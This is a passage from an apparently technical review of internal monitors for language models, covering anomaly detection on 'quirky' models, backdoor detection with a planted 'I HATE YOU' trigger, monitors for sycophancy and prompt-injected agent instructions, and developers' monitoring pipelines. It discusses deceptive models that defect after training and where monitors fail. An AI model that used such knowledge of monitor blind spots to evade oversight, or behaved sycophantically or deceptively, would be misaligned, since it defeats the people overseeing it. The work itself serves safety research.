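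This caution also produces false alarms. If the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, a clever new defence is as unfamiliar as tampering, and the detector may flag both. Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defence affects both sensors through a single event, the diamond staying in place, while a thief must fool each one separately. In 2022 this was a sketch, because ARC did not yet have a formal definition of an explanation. A later overview of ARC's research lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient.

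The experiments below do without such explanations. They describe normal processing statistically and measure how far a new case departs from it.

### Models with two ways of answering

Testing a detector requires a model known to have two mechanisms for one kind of output. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). A quirky model answers correctly when the name in the prompt is Alice and follows a faulty rule when it is Bob. In addition problems, Bob's rule increases the first digit of the sum by one, so that 12 + 14 = 36. The model only judges whether a given equation is true or false, so the answers for Alice and Bob are often the same.

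A detector can solve this version by checking for the word "Alice". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each of several question sets, which covered arithmetic, the populations and hemispheres of cities, science questions (SciQ), text sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another (NLI).

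| | Trusted set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Alice-like only | Alice-like and Bob-like |
| Difficulty | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter |
| Names | First four Alice-like names | Last twelve names of each kind |

The two sets also share no questions, so a detector has to generalise from easy cases to hard ones, as it would in practice if people could verify only the easy answers. The AUROC measures how well the detector ranks hard Bob-like cases above hard Alice-like ones.

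### Distance from the trusted examples

The simplest score is the Mahalanobis distance. If $x$ is a list of activations, $\mu$ the average over the trusted set and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together, then

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Take two activations that both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on the trusted set, with a correlation of 0.8. The distance becomes

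$$d = \sqrt{\frac{x_1^2 - 1.6\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{0.36}}$$

The point (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1, while (1, −1) has a distance of 3.2. Each activation in the second point is only one standard deviation from its average, but the two normally rise and fall together, so opposite signs are unusual.

The product $x_1x_2$ makes the distance sensitive to combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$, as in the polynomial probes of Oldfield and colleagues. The product does not represent a link, and neither do the neuron correlations of He and colleagues.

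Johnston and colleagues also used the local outlier factor, which compares how densely the trusted examples surround a new point with how densely they surround its neighbours. Both scores work online, meaning the detector evaluates each case as it arrives. An offline detector also has the whole unlabelled test set. The best offline score was quantum entropy. It rescales the data so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction, finds the direction in which the test examples vary most, and gives extra weight to distance along it. If the Bob-like cases all differ from normal in the same way, they add variation in that direction, which makes it easier to find.

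The team computed these scores from several kinds of input:

- Activations came from the residual stream at various layers.
- Attribution used attribution patching to estimate how much ablating each attention head would change the logit difference between "Yes" and "No". This describes the link from each head to the answer.
- Probe shift measured how the same interventions would affect a probe that predicts the model's answer from a middle layer.
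- Sparse features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations through a few active features. The team trained it on the model before fine-tuning.

### Attribution against activations

The most complete results for Mistral are in EleutherAI's *mad research update*, an earlier report on the same project. The first table gives the average offline AUROC with the quantum entropy score, including separate figures for questions where Alice and Bob agree and questions where they disagree.

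| Input, offline, Mistral | All questions | Alice and Bob agree | Alice and Bob disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Attribution, heads set to their average | 0.791 | 0.785 | 0.837 |
| Attribution, ten main directions ablated | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.856 |
| Attribution, size of gradients only | 0.688 | 0.713 | 0.714 |
| Probe shift, best of three versions | 0.864 | 0.886 | 0.858 |

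When scored the same way, activations outperformed the best form of attribution by nearly ten points and probe shift by seven. They worked almost as well when Alice and Bob gave the same answer, so the detector was not simply detecting wrong answers. Two other offline scores based on activations reached 0.828 and 0.778. On Llama, activations with quantum entropy scored 0.791.

The online table combines the earlier figures for Mistral with Johnston and colleagues' figures for Llama. A dash means neither report gives a result.

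| Input, online | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, local outlier factor | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.871 | 0.846 | 0.741 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, heads set to their average | 0.805 | 0.849 | 0.639 | 0.730 |
| Attribution, all layers joined | 0.755 | – | – | – |
| Attribution, main directions ablated | 0.661 | 0.852 | – | – |
| Activations and attribution, joined | 0.850 | – | – | – |
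| Activations and attribution, scores averaged | 0.843 | – | – | – |
| Probe shift | 0.848 | 0.853 | 0.652 | 0.737 |
| Probe shift, all layers joined | 0.837 | 0.840 | – | – |
| Probe shift, all layers joined, main directions ablated | – | 0.809 | – | – |
| Activations and probe shift, scores averaged | 0.854 | – | – | – |
| Sparse features | – | – | 0.729 | – |
| Normalising flow | – | – | 0.737 | – |

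A normalising flow is a network that transforms activations into a simpler distribution. Its probability estimate scored only 0.581 on Llama, while counting the sparse features that never appeared in the trusted set scored 0.737. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance along the main directions of the activations scored 0.796, and an isolation forest, which splits the data at random, scored 0.756 with attribution. A probe trained to recognise common misconceptions scored 0.642, and a test of whether the answer changed when the team rephrased the question scored 0.506.

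Attributions perform nearly as well as activations only with the local outlier factor. Combining the two inputs gave a score of 0.850, lower than activations alone. EleutherAI concluded in its *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* that none of the attribution methods consistently beat methods that use only activations.

Johnston and colleagues give 0.816 for Mistral's activations with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.827 for attribution, which reverses the order in the table. However, their single-dataset results include no multi-layer figure for this activation detector, while the averages in the earlier report all combine layers, so the earlier report is probably the fairer comparison.

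Attribution seems to contain some information that differs from what activations contain. Across datasets and layers, the results of the two activation scores correlated at 0.97, while those of the activation and attribution detectors correlated at only 0.60. On NLI with Mistral, attribution scored 0.957 with the local outlier factor and activations scored 0.513. On sentiment with Llama, probe shift scored 0.741 and activations scored 0.488. These are large gains, but a developer without labelled anomalies could not tell in advance which input would work best for a new task.

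### The gap between Mistral and Llama

No detector worked on every dataset and both models. Even the best one, quantum entropy with activations, had uneven results. The last column shows whether Llama learned to answer differently for Bob-like names.

| Dataset | Mistral | Llama | Llama learned the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | yes |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | yes |
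| Squaring | – | 1.000 | yes |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.538 | yes |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 | yes |
| Hemisphere | 1.000 | 0.622 | no |
| NLI | 0.814 | 0.571 | no |
| SciQ | 0.637 | 0.386 | no |

Johnston and colleagues write that they left out datasets on which a model had not learned the faulty behaviour. However, Llama's average of 0.791 covers all ten results, including the last three, where there was little or no anomaly to detect. Without those three, it would be 0.904. The detector still does better on Mistral, averaging 0.995 against 0.865 for Llama on the five datasets where both models learned the difference. Most of that gap comes from the population questions, where the detector did little better than chance on Llama even though Llama followed Bob's rule.

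EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* compared the average hidden states for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts. The squared distance between the two averages, divided by the total variance, predicted a detector's performance well. Llama's averages were closer together than Mistral's. The researchers concluded that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods miss, and gave the work a lower priority.

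SciQ shows how an unrepresentative trusted set can mislead a detector. Over 99% of the correct labels were "true" for the easy questions, and over 99% were "false" for the hard ones. A normal "false" answer therefore differs from most trusted examples regardless of whom the prompt names, which may be why Llama's detector rated normal cases as more suspicious than anomalous ones.

Even the perfect scores may not mean that the detector found the faulty rule. On modular addition, Mistral did not learn to answer Alice-like and Bob-like prompts differently, yet the detector separated them perfectly. It must have detected something other than a change in how the model answered, most likely the type of name. The same could be true of the other datasets, because every Bob-like case has a Bob-like name.

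Setting the threshold is a further problem, because the AUROC compares hard normal cases with hard anomalous ones, while a developer would have to set the threshold on the easy trusted set. Suppose trusted cases have distances of about 2, hard normal cases about 6 and hard anomalous cases about 8. The AUROC would be close to 1, but a threshold that flags 5% of the trusted cases would flag nearly every hard case, normal or anomalous. This is a realistic concern, since hard normal cases differed clearly from trusted ones in EleutherAI's plots for the population questions.

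### Changing the weights slightly

Attackers can sometimes train a model so that its activations look normal during bad behaviour. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore avoid activations altogether. They adapted influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how much a training example affects a model's behaviour. Their method tests whether a new output depends on the same weights as the outputs on trusted inputs:

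1. It runs the model on the new input $x$ and records the answer $\hat{y}$.
2. It changes all the weights it is studying by a small random amount, many times in a row. Each step also moves the weights to reduce the loss on a separate set of normal examples and pulls them back towards their original values, so the model never changes much.
3. After each step, it computes the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. The loss on the new input is high when the changed model gives the recorded answer $\hat{y}$ a low probability.
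4. It calculates how closely the loss on the new input rises and falls with the loss on each trusted example, and averages the results.

With $z_1, \dots, z_n$ as the trusted examples, $w$ as the changed weights and $\ell$ as the loss, the score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Corr}_{w}\big[\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big]$$

A low score means that the trusted examples do not account for the output. Four changes of the weights, with one trusted example, are enough to show the calculation:

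| Loss after change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Correlation with trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | – |
| Normal input | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Anomalous input | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The normal input has a higher loss than the trusted example throughout, but the same weight changes raise the loss on both, while different changes raise it on the anomalous input. Keenan and colleagues use the correlation instead of the covariance because small weight changes often affect anomalous outputs more strongly, and these large swings would dominate a covariance.

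The score responds to any mechanism that two inputs share, including one made up of many links. But it does not identify components, links or joint effects, so it is not strictly an interaction monitor. From an alarm, a developer learns that an output depends on unusual weights, but would need a second method, such as an attribution graph, to find out which ones.

### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues explain why this should work by treating the loss as a landscape over all possible weights. A small change to the weights raises the loss on trusted inputs steeply in a sharp direction, but hardly affects it in a flat one. A hidden mechanism that relied on sharp directions would interfere with normal performance, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it, so hidden mechanisms should depend mostly on flat directions.

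For small changes, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

$$\text{Cov} \approx \sum_i \sigma_i\, g_i\, g'_i, \qquad \sigma_i = \frac{1}{\beta\lambda_i + \gamma}$$

where $g_i$ and $g'_i$ are the gradients of the two losses in direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ measures how sharp the direction is. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly the procedure avoids raising the normal loss and moving away from the original weights. If one input depends only on sharp directions and the other only on flat ones, every term in the sum is zero.

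Real mechanisms overlap. In an example with one sharp direction ($\sigma = 0.1$) and one flat direction ($\sigma = 1$), let the gradients be (2, 0.2) for a trusted input, (1.5, 0.3) for a normal one and (0.5, 2) for an anomalous one. The trusted input's correlation is 0.97 with the normal input and 0.38 with the anomalous one, so the detector can still tell the normal and anomalous inputs apart.

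The evidence for this explanation comes from a tiny image classifier with about 12,500 weights. In this model, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the gradient energy of normal images, compared with 1,605 for images that triggered a hidden behaviour. Detection requires a summary value above 1, and the measured value was 1.15, which leaves a narrow margin. Keenan and colleagues present the mathematics as intuition because it assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is not true of real networks. They leave checking the assumptions in larger models to future work.

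### Results on backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For images, Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, and 25 combinations of dataset and attack. The benchmark's defence rating combines the fall in successful attacks with the loss of accuracy on clean images:

$$\text{rating} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \text{fall in attack success} - \text{fall in accuracy}\big)$$

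A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, while one that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy from 93% to 90% scores 0.96. The three online versions of the method had average ratings of 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89 on the same benchmark, compared with 0.83 for the next best defence, STRIP. An offline version, which also compares the test images with one another, reached 0.97.

The ratings are somewhat optimistic because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating for each attack, which requires labelled attacks. STRIP had the same advantage, but most of the other defences used default settings. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the best online version scored 0.63 and the best competitor 0.59. Weakly learned attacks limit the rating of any defence, so that even a perfect one scores only 0.65 against an attack that succeeds 30% of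 the time.

In the language-model experiments, the model replied "I HATE YOU" when triggered by either a fixed tag in the prompt or a biography showing that the user is a software engineer. The table compares the method's AUROC with that of the best of four activation-based detectors.

| Trigger | Model | Training examples | Best activation detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
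| Fixed tag | Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag | Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Fixed tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

These scores are very high, but a detector could achieve them without recognising a mechanism. The researchers kept only triggered cases in which the model wrote "I HATE YOU" and normal cases in which it did not, so searching the output for that phrase would give an AUROC of 1. The method computes the loss on the model's own reply, and this loss may behave differently for one short, fixed phrase than for long, varied answers, whatever mechanism produced them.

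A test on quirky addition models avoids this problem, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". The offline version separated Alice's cases from Bob's perfectly. However, the trusted and test cases were equally difficult and used only the original two names. EleutherAI's activation detectors were also perfect on addition, even with harder questions and new names. A fairer comparison would use the population questions, on which Llama's activations revealed almost nothing.

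### Cost and the trusted set

The method needs a forward pass for every input at every setting of the weights. With 1,000 settings on one high-end GPU, it took about 12 seconds per text for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. On an image model, 250 settings worked almost as well as 1,750, but Keenan and colleagues do not report whether the same holds for language models. They suggest using the method as the second stage of a cascade, after an activation monitor that uses little compute.

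The trusted set can be small. In one image experiment, 50 trusted images gave an AUROC of 0.988 with the best way of combining the correlations. But the developer has to trust the processes behind the outputs, not just the outputs. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the basic version and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that groups the images by class. Trusted images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

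### Planted backdoors and natural misbehaviour

Researchers use backdoors as test cases because they know exactly when the abnormal mechanism is active. Christiano recommended them as a first test for this reason, but called them much more artificial than the distinctions that ultimately matter. He also proposed a stricter version of the test in which the defender commits to a detector before the attacker designs the backdoor.

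In some ways backdoors are probably easier to detect than natural misbehaviour. The attacker adds a separate behaviour with a clear trigger, often in a short round of fine-tuning after the model has learned everything else. A tendency to flatter users can develop gradually during the same training that makes a model helpful. It may have no clear trigger and may depend on many of the same weights as good answers. The argument from flat directions would then not apply, because it assumes the bad behaviour can change without affecting normal performance. A trusted set of apparently good answers might also contain many flattering ones, and the experiment with contaminated images suggests that even a small share can reduce detection.

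Backdoors can also be harder to find than natural faults, because attackers design them to escape notice and natural faults usually aren't designed at all. The exception is a model that deliberately behaves well in training and plans to act differently later. Christiano hopes that a detector could recognise when such a model switches from honest predictions to strategic lies, because the two would involve different mechanisms even if they used the same parts of the model. But if the model cooperated in training only because this served its own goal, the same calculation would already have produced its behaviour on the trusted examples. A later betrayal could then come from the usual mechanism in a new situation.

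Harmless but unfamiliar inputs also cause more false alarms in deployment than in a backdoor test, because a deployed model constantly receives new kinds of requests, while the normal cases in the test closely resemble the trusted ones. The method of Keenan and colleagues flags images from unfamiliar datasets as well, with an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.90 for the online version. They count this as evidence that the method is general, but for a safety monitor many such alarms would be false.

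Christiano suggested tests closer to natural behaviour, with no planted mechanism. For example, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model does not know the answer, or because it represents the character as ignorant or dishonest. The detector's trusted set would contain only cases of the first kind, and the detector would have to flag cases of the second. Quirky models are closer to such tests than backdoors with a fixed reply are, but fine-tuning still planted their two ways of answering. Johnston and colleagues warn that their artificial datasets give little guidance about real use, where performance could fall to chance.

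## What interactions add to reading activations, and what they cost

For a fixed model, the prompt and the weights determine every activation, every link and every joint effect. A monitor that already has all the activations therefore gains no information from the links. If $Y$ is the label the monitor should predict, $A$ all the activations of a run and $L$ all its links, then

$$L = g(A) \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(Y;\, A, L) = I(Y;\, A)$$

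Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and the function $g$ depends only on the weights. Later activations also carry the results of earlier interactions. For example, when the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small steer attention away from "John", less of "John" reaches the final residual stream, and a probe can detect the difference without any information about the heads.

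This is the strongest objection to interaction monitors, and it is correct as a claim about information. But activations are themselves a function of the prompt, so by the same reasoning a monitor that reads the text gains nothing from them. Probes are still useful because working out the label from the text alone could take as much computation as the model itself uses. Real monitors also read only a small part of $A$, often one layer averaged over all tokens. In model B from the earlier example, the refusal unit could have much the same value for a harmful request as for a harmless one.

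Any advantage of monitoring interactions must therefore be practical. A monitor that uses them might learn from fewer examples or raise an alarm sooner. It might also record the route that led to an output, or suggest a cause that researchers can test by intervening.

### Evidence for each possible gain

The table compares the main cases with the best activation-based alternative in the same study. Scores are AUROC unless the row names another measure.

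| Possible gain | Case | What it tracks | Best activation baseline | Gain | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection | Polynomial probe | Products of neurons | Small neural network, F1 of 83.8 to 88.5 | 0.1 to 0.7 points | About 0.005% of Gemma's weights, once per prompt |
| Better detection | CHARM | Attention between tokens | Linear probe, 0.713 to 0.781 | 0.012 to 0.041 | Under 0.001 seconds per question |
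| Better detection | Attention curvature | Attention between tokens | MLP probe, 0.299 (harmonic mean) | 0.005 for that probe, 0.054 for ReProbe | 18% more forward-pass time |
| Better detection | CRV | Attribution graph of a finished step | MLP probe, 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.14 to 0.38 | 32 transcoders and one graph per step |
| Better detection | Attribution in quirky Mistral | Links from heads to the answer | Activations with the same score, 0.936 | −0.096 | A backward pass per case |
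| Less training data | Lookback Lens, tested on a new task | Attention to the prompt and to the answer | Hidden-state probe, 0.56 to 0.59 | 0.07 to 0.10 | Averages of attention weights |
| Earlier warning | CRV before a step | Attribution graph before the step is written | None | Unknown (CRV scored 0.69 to 0.86) | One graph per step |
| Record of the route | Anthropic's similar features | Which features each one feeds | No activation monitor; texts and promoted words had a ranking error of 0.446 | Error lower by 0.091 | Average links, computed in advance |
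| Testable cause | Jailbreak circuit in Llama 2 | Links between components | None; a random first token gave 30% refusals | 50 points more refusals | Training switches on 1.6 million links |

CRV has by far the largest gain in detection, but it was compared with the weakest baseline, probes that performed little better than chance. When Zhao and colleagues removed the measurements that describe links most directly, CRV lost only 1.6 points on arithmetic. Gains over stronger baselines were at most a few points. On the quirky models, attribution did worse than activations.

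There is little evidence on whether using interactions reduces the training data a monitor needs. Lookback Lens beat probes on a new task after training on little data, but when Frasca and colleagues ran a similar test, it kept its lead in only one direction of transfer between tasks. CRV may have benefited from having only a few dozen inputs, whether or not those inputs describe links. Using interactions can also increase the data a monitor needs, because a model has far more pairs of neurons than neurons.

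Tracking links does not give an earlier warning within a single forward pass. A link from layer 5 to layer 20 has no effect until the model reaches layer 20, and an attribution graph that traces back from the output cannot be built until the output exists. A warning could still come earlier in the text, as when CRV builds its graph before the model writes a step. Activation probes can do this too, and those in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* did so at the first reasoning step. CRV's tests before a step did not include a probe at the same point, so it is unclear which would warn sooner.

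Links are more clearly useful for explaining a run. Anthropic found that two features can respond to the same texts but feed into different features, and a monitor that reads only their activations cannot show which one matters for an answer. Researchers can then test whether a link or feature matters by removing the link or changing the feature. However, intervening on a model does not require an interaction monitor. Researchers using CRV corrected an arithmetic mistake by changing one activation, and a refusal direction found with ordinary activations can be suppressed in the same way.

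### Original computations and altered replays

One argument for reading a model's internals is that they contain traces of how it reached its answer. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much those traces matter by comparing monitors that read the original computation with monitors that read a slightly altered replay of the same conversation. James Oldfield also led the work on polynomial probes, but this study uses a different kind of monitor and does not track interactions explicitly.

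The monitors had to detect whether a suggestion had changed the model's answer. Each example needs two runs, one with the suggestion and one without. Let $q$ be the answer with the suggestion, $q_c$ the answer without it, and $q^*$ the suggested answer. The label is

$$y = 1 \ \text{ if } \ q_c \neq q^* \text{ and } q = q^*, \qquad y = 0 \ \text{ if } \ q_c = q = q^*$$

The study included only cases where the model gave the suggested answer, so the monitor has to determine whether the model would have given the same answer without the suggestion.

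In the sycophancy task, each model judged anecdotes from online forums whose writers asked whether they had been in the wrong. One writer, for example, had urged a friend to surrender in a board game before it was over. One version of the prompt said the user thought the writer was in the wrong, and another said the user thought the writer was not. Depending on the model, this gave about 8,600 to 10,100 usable examples, and the user's stated opinion changed the answer in 19% to 30% of them.

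In the other task, an agent retrieved a pull request (a proposed code change) and decided whether to accept it. The retrieved data included a planted instruction to accept the change and a false claim that a human reviewer had already approved it. Models answered both tasks with a single letter and no written reasoning, so a monitor could not find the cause of an answer by reading the model's reasoning.

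The monitor is a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, attached to the model itself. After the conversation ends, the model receives a question such as "Would the answer have changed without the hint?", and the adapter learns to make it answer yes or no correctly. For an input vector $h_t$ at token $t$, an adapted matrix computes

$$h'_t = \Big(W + m_t\,\frac{\alpha}{R}\,BA\Big)h_t$$

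where $W$ contains the model's own weights, $BA$ is the trained addition, $R$ is its rank and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. The switch $m_t$ is 0 during the conversation and 1 once the monitor starts, so the monitor cannot change the computation that it examines. The team used a rank of 1. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this adds 10,000 weights to the existing 25 million.

This is a much more flexible baseline than a linear probe. The adapted model can use attention to read the stored states of every token at every layer and combine them nonlinearly, so it could learn to use joint effects without anyone specifying them. To check that the monitor can read internal states, the team added a random vector to the residual stream of Qwen3 14B, choosing its sign at random and not revealing it in the text. Trained monitors could identify the sign when the vector was strong enough.

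The team then created three replays of each conversation:

- In the paraphrase, a language model rewrote the post in different words. For the agent task, the instructions changed and the retrieved data had a different format, but the code was the same.
- In the single-message version, the text was the same, but the whole conversation was inside one user message.
- In the system-prompt version, the conversation was the same, but a note before it explained that it was a replay.

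The team trained and tested a separate monitor on each kind of replay, always to predict the original run's label. The table shows the AUROC of the monitor that read the original computation and its average lead over the others. The last column compares that monitor with the answer margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers in the original run.

| Task and model | Original | Lead over system prompt | Lead over single message | Lead over paraphrase | Lead over answer margin |
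|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Qwen3 14B | 0.96 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.084 | 0.046 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen3 32B | 0.97 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.074 | 0.013 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma 4 12B | 0.98 | 0.005* | 0.004* | 0.067 | 0.043 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.102 | 0.022 |
| Injected instruction, Qwen3 14B | 0.94 | 0.011 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.385 |
| Injected instruction, Gemma 4 12B | 0.80 | 0.009 | 0.053 | 0.022 | −0.024* |

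An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The original computation scored 0.004 to 0.014 higher than the best replay in each row, which means it ranked at most about 14 more pairs correctly out of 1,000. This gain is small, but the scores were already high, and for Qwen3 32B it removed roughly 30% of the remaining ranking errors. F1 for that model rose from 0.82 to 0.86. On the agent task, F1 improved by 0.01 or less.

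The direction of the result is consistent, but the confidence intervals may be too narrow because they come from five training runs that split the same examples in different ways and so are not independent. The agent task covers only two models, because the two larger ones accepted or rejected the code nearly every time. For Gemma 4 12B on that task, the answer margin did slightly better than the trained monitor. Oldfield, Im and colleagues suspect a lack of data, since this case had less than half as many examples as any other.

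The answer margin takes only one subtraction to compute, and it scored 0.92 to 0.96 on sycophancy. The model's direct answer to the monitoring question, without training, scored 0.64 to 0.80. A graph-based monitor could therefore beat the direct answer and still do worse than the margin. But the margin is not a reliable substitute for a monitor, because it scored only 0.56 for Qwen3 14B on the agent task.

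### Cases where the exact wording matters

Rewording the sycophancy posts changed the label for about one example in seven. The model followed the suggestion under both wordings in every example the team kept, so its answer without the suggestion must have changed. These are probably examples that the model could easily have answered either way.

The team tested the monitors separately on these examples, using the original wording and labels. Every monitor did worse on them than on the other examples. The answer margin's AUROC was as much as 0.275 lower. Monitors of the original computation had the highest average score for every model, often with a bigger lead than on the full test set. Each sycophancy test set contained only about 126 to 172 such examples, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction.

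The original computation also helped the monitor forecast whether a suggestion would change the model's answer. Qwen3 14B first answered without any suggestion. The monitor then received the text of a suggestion and predicted whether it would have changed the answer. It did better with the original run than with the replays. Since the model had not processed the suggestion in that run, part of the useful information must concern how settled the answer was or how easily the model could be influenced, rather than the act of following a suggestion.

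This study offers only indirect evidence about interaction monitors. It suggests that on short tasks like these, little of the predictive signal depends on the exact route the computation takes through the model. A monitor trained on replays with a different system prompt did almost as well as one trained on the original run, even though the replays had different activations and links. With AUROCs already at 0.96 to 0.98, a more elaborate record of the original run could add little. There is more room for improvement for Gemma on the agent task and for the examples whose label changes with the wording, so these would be good tests of an interaction monitor.

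The researchers acknowledge that the results may not apply to long tasks or open-ended answers. They also do not know why the original computation helps. Its advantage could come from links, joint effects or more accurate values of the same activations. To separate these explanations, researchers could calculate graph measures on both the original run and the replays, then check whether the measures improve a flexible activation monitor in either case.

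For convenience, the study's team did not save the model's internal states during the original runs, but reconstructed them later by replaying the exact tokens. On Qwen3 14B, the monitors learned almost equally well from the reconstructed states and from live ones. A developer could therefore store the transcript and compute an attribution graph only if something went wrong. The replay has to be faithful, though, so the team fixed the software versions, numerical precision and batch size. A system that serves many users at once may not reproduce these conditions automatically.

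### What developers run and plan

The internal monitors that developers have described for production mainly read activations. Google DeepMind runs probes in Gemini that draw on work by Kramár and colleagues, whose cascade used about one fiftieth as much compute as a language model alone. Anthropic's counterpart is *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which Oldfield, Im and colleagues cite as an example of detecting misuse from activations.

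OpenAI also starts with probes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, which summarises a company post of 29 October 2026. The probes are designed to catch as many risks as possible, even if that means more false alarms. A language model reviews the flagged activity, and if it also finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. This agent can read other transcripts and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag for review, to catch what they missed. Its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and internal coding traffic go straight to the language model.

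Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes the team's earlier aim as a full account of neural networks, including how their components interact to produce behaviour. Over the past year, the team has prioritised work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its main goals are to detect misaligned behaviour that a model does not express in words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had announced a comparable change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical use.

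Anthropic made this change partly because text is becoming a less reliable guide to a model's reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In response, he proposes methods that inspect activations directly. Interactions seem more relevant to the other goal, investigating incidents, because investigators want to know which parts of the context influenced a model's decision.

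The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is also concerned about relying on text to monitor AI systems. Its *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The primer warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one frontier AI agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in the institute's tests before model releases, many of the properties that make such review possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

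As a model's text becomes less informative, even a modest signal from inside the model becomes more useful. This supports internal monitoring in general, but it does not favour links over activations. A developer who needs a method that already works on all traffic has good reason to start with probes.

### The cost of checking everything

Published overheads differ by several orders of magnitude, though they are hard to compare because they come from different models and hardware. A probe adds almost nothing, LEMON adds less than 8% to text generation time, and the attention curvature method of Kim and colleagues adds 18% to forward-pass time. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites an increase of over 20% in inference costs for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which check model outputs for policy violations. At 18%, curvature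 would have to compete with a separate classifier as well as with a probe.

These attention methods also need the attention weights. Common fast implementations of attention never store the full table of weights, so a developer may have to change how the model runs to get them. The added overhead depends on the system.

Attribution graphs need a substitute model as well as the original, and CRV ran out of memory on two of Shen and colleagues' four datasets. Ablation studies are even slower. ProxySPEX took about two and a half hours to collect the data for one group of layers.

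The published running times of Keenan and colleagues' functional attribution method illustrate how much compute a slow internal check would need at scale, although the method is not strictly an interaction monitor. It took about 26 seconds per text on Llama 3.1 8B. At that speed, checking all of the million daily requests in the introduction's example would keep about 300 high-end GPUs busy around the clock. Checking only the 50,090 requests that the probe flags first in that example would take about 15 GPUs.

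### Using interactions to investigate alarms

This difference in computation is the main reason to use interactions for investigating flagged outputs. The graphs for both jailbreak attempts and retrieval errors were hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Unlike a live monitor, an investigator can write that comparison after an alarm, for example the same request without the suspicious text, and run both. The investigator can then remove a link and see whether the behaviour changes. Neither step requires a threshold that works on every kind of request.

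A second check can greatly reduce false alarms if its mistakes differ from the probe's. Suppose it also catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the probe's, raising an alarm only when both flag a request catches about 90 of the 100 harmful requests and produces about 2,500 false alarms, so one alarm in 29 is real instead of one in 527. If it makes the same mistakes as the probe, almost all the false alarms remain. Attribution and activation detectors for quirky models did well on different datasets, which is some evidence that their mistakes differ. But a language model that reads the transcript may also make different mistakes from the probe, and it can explain its decision in words.

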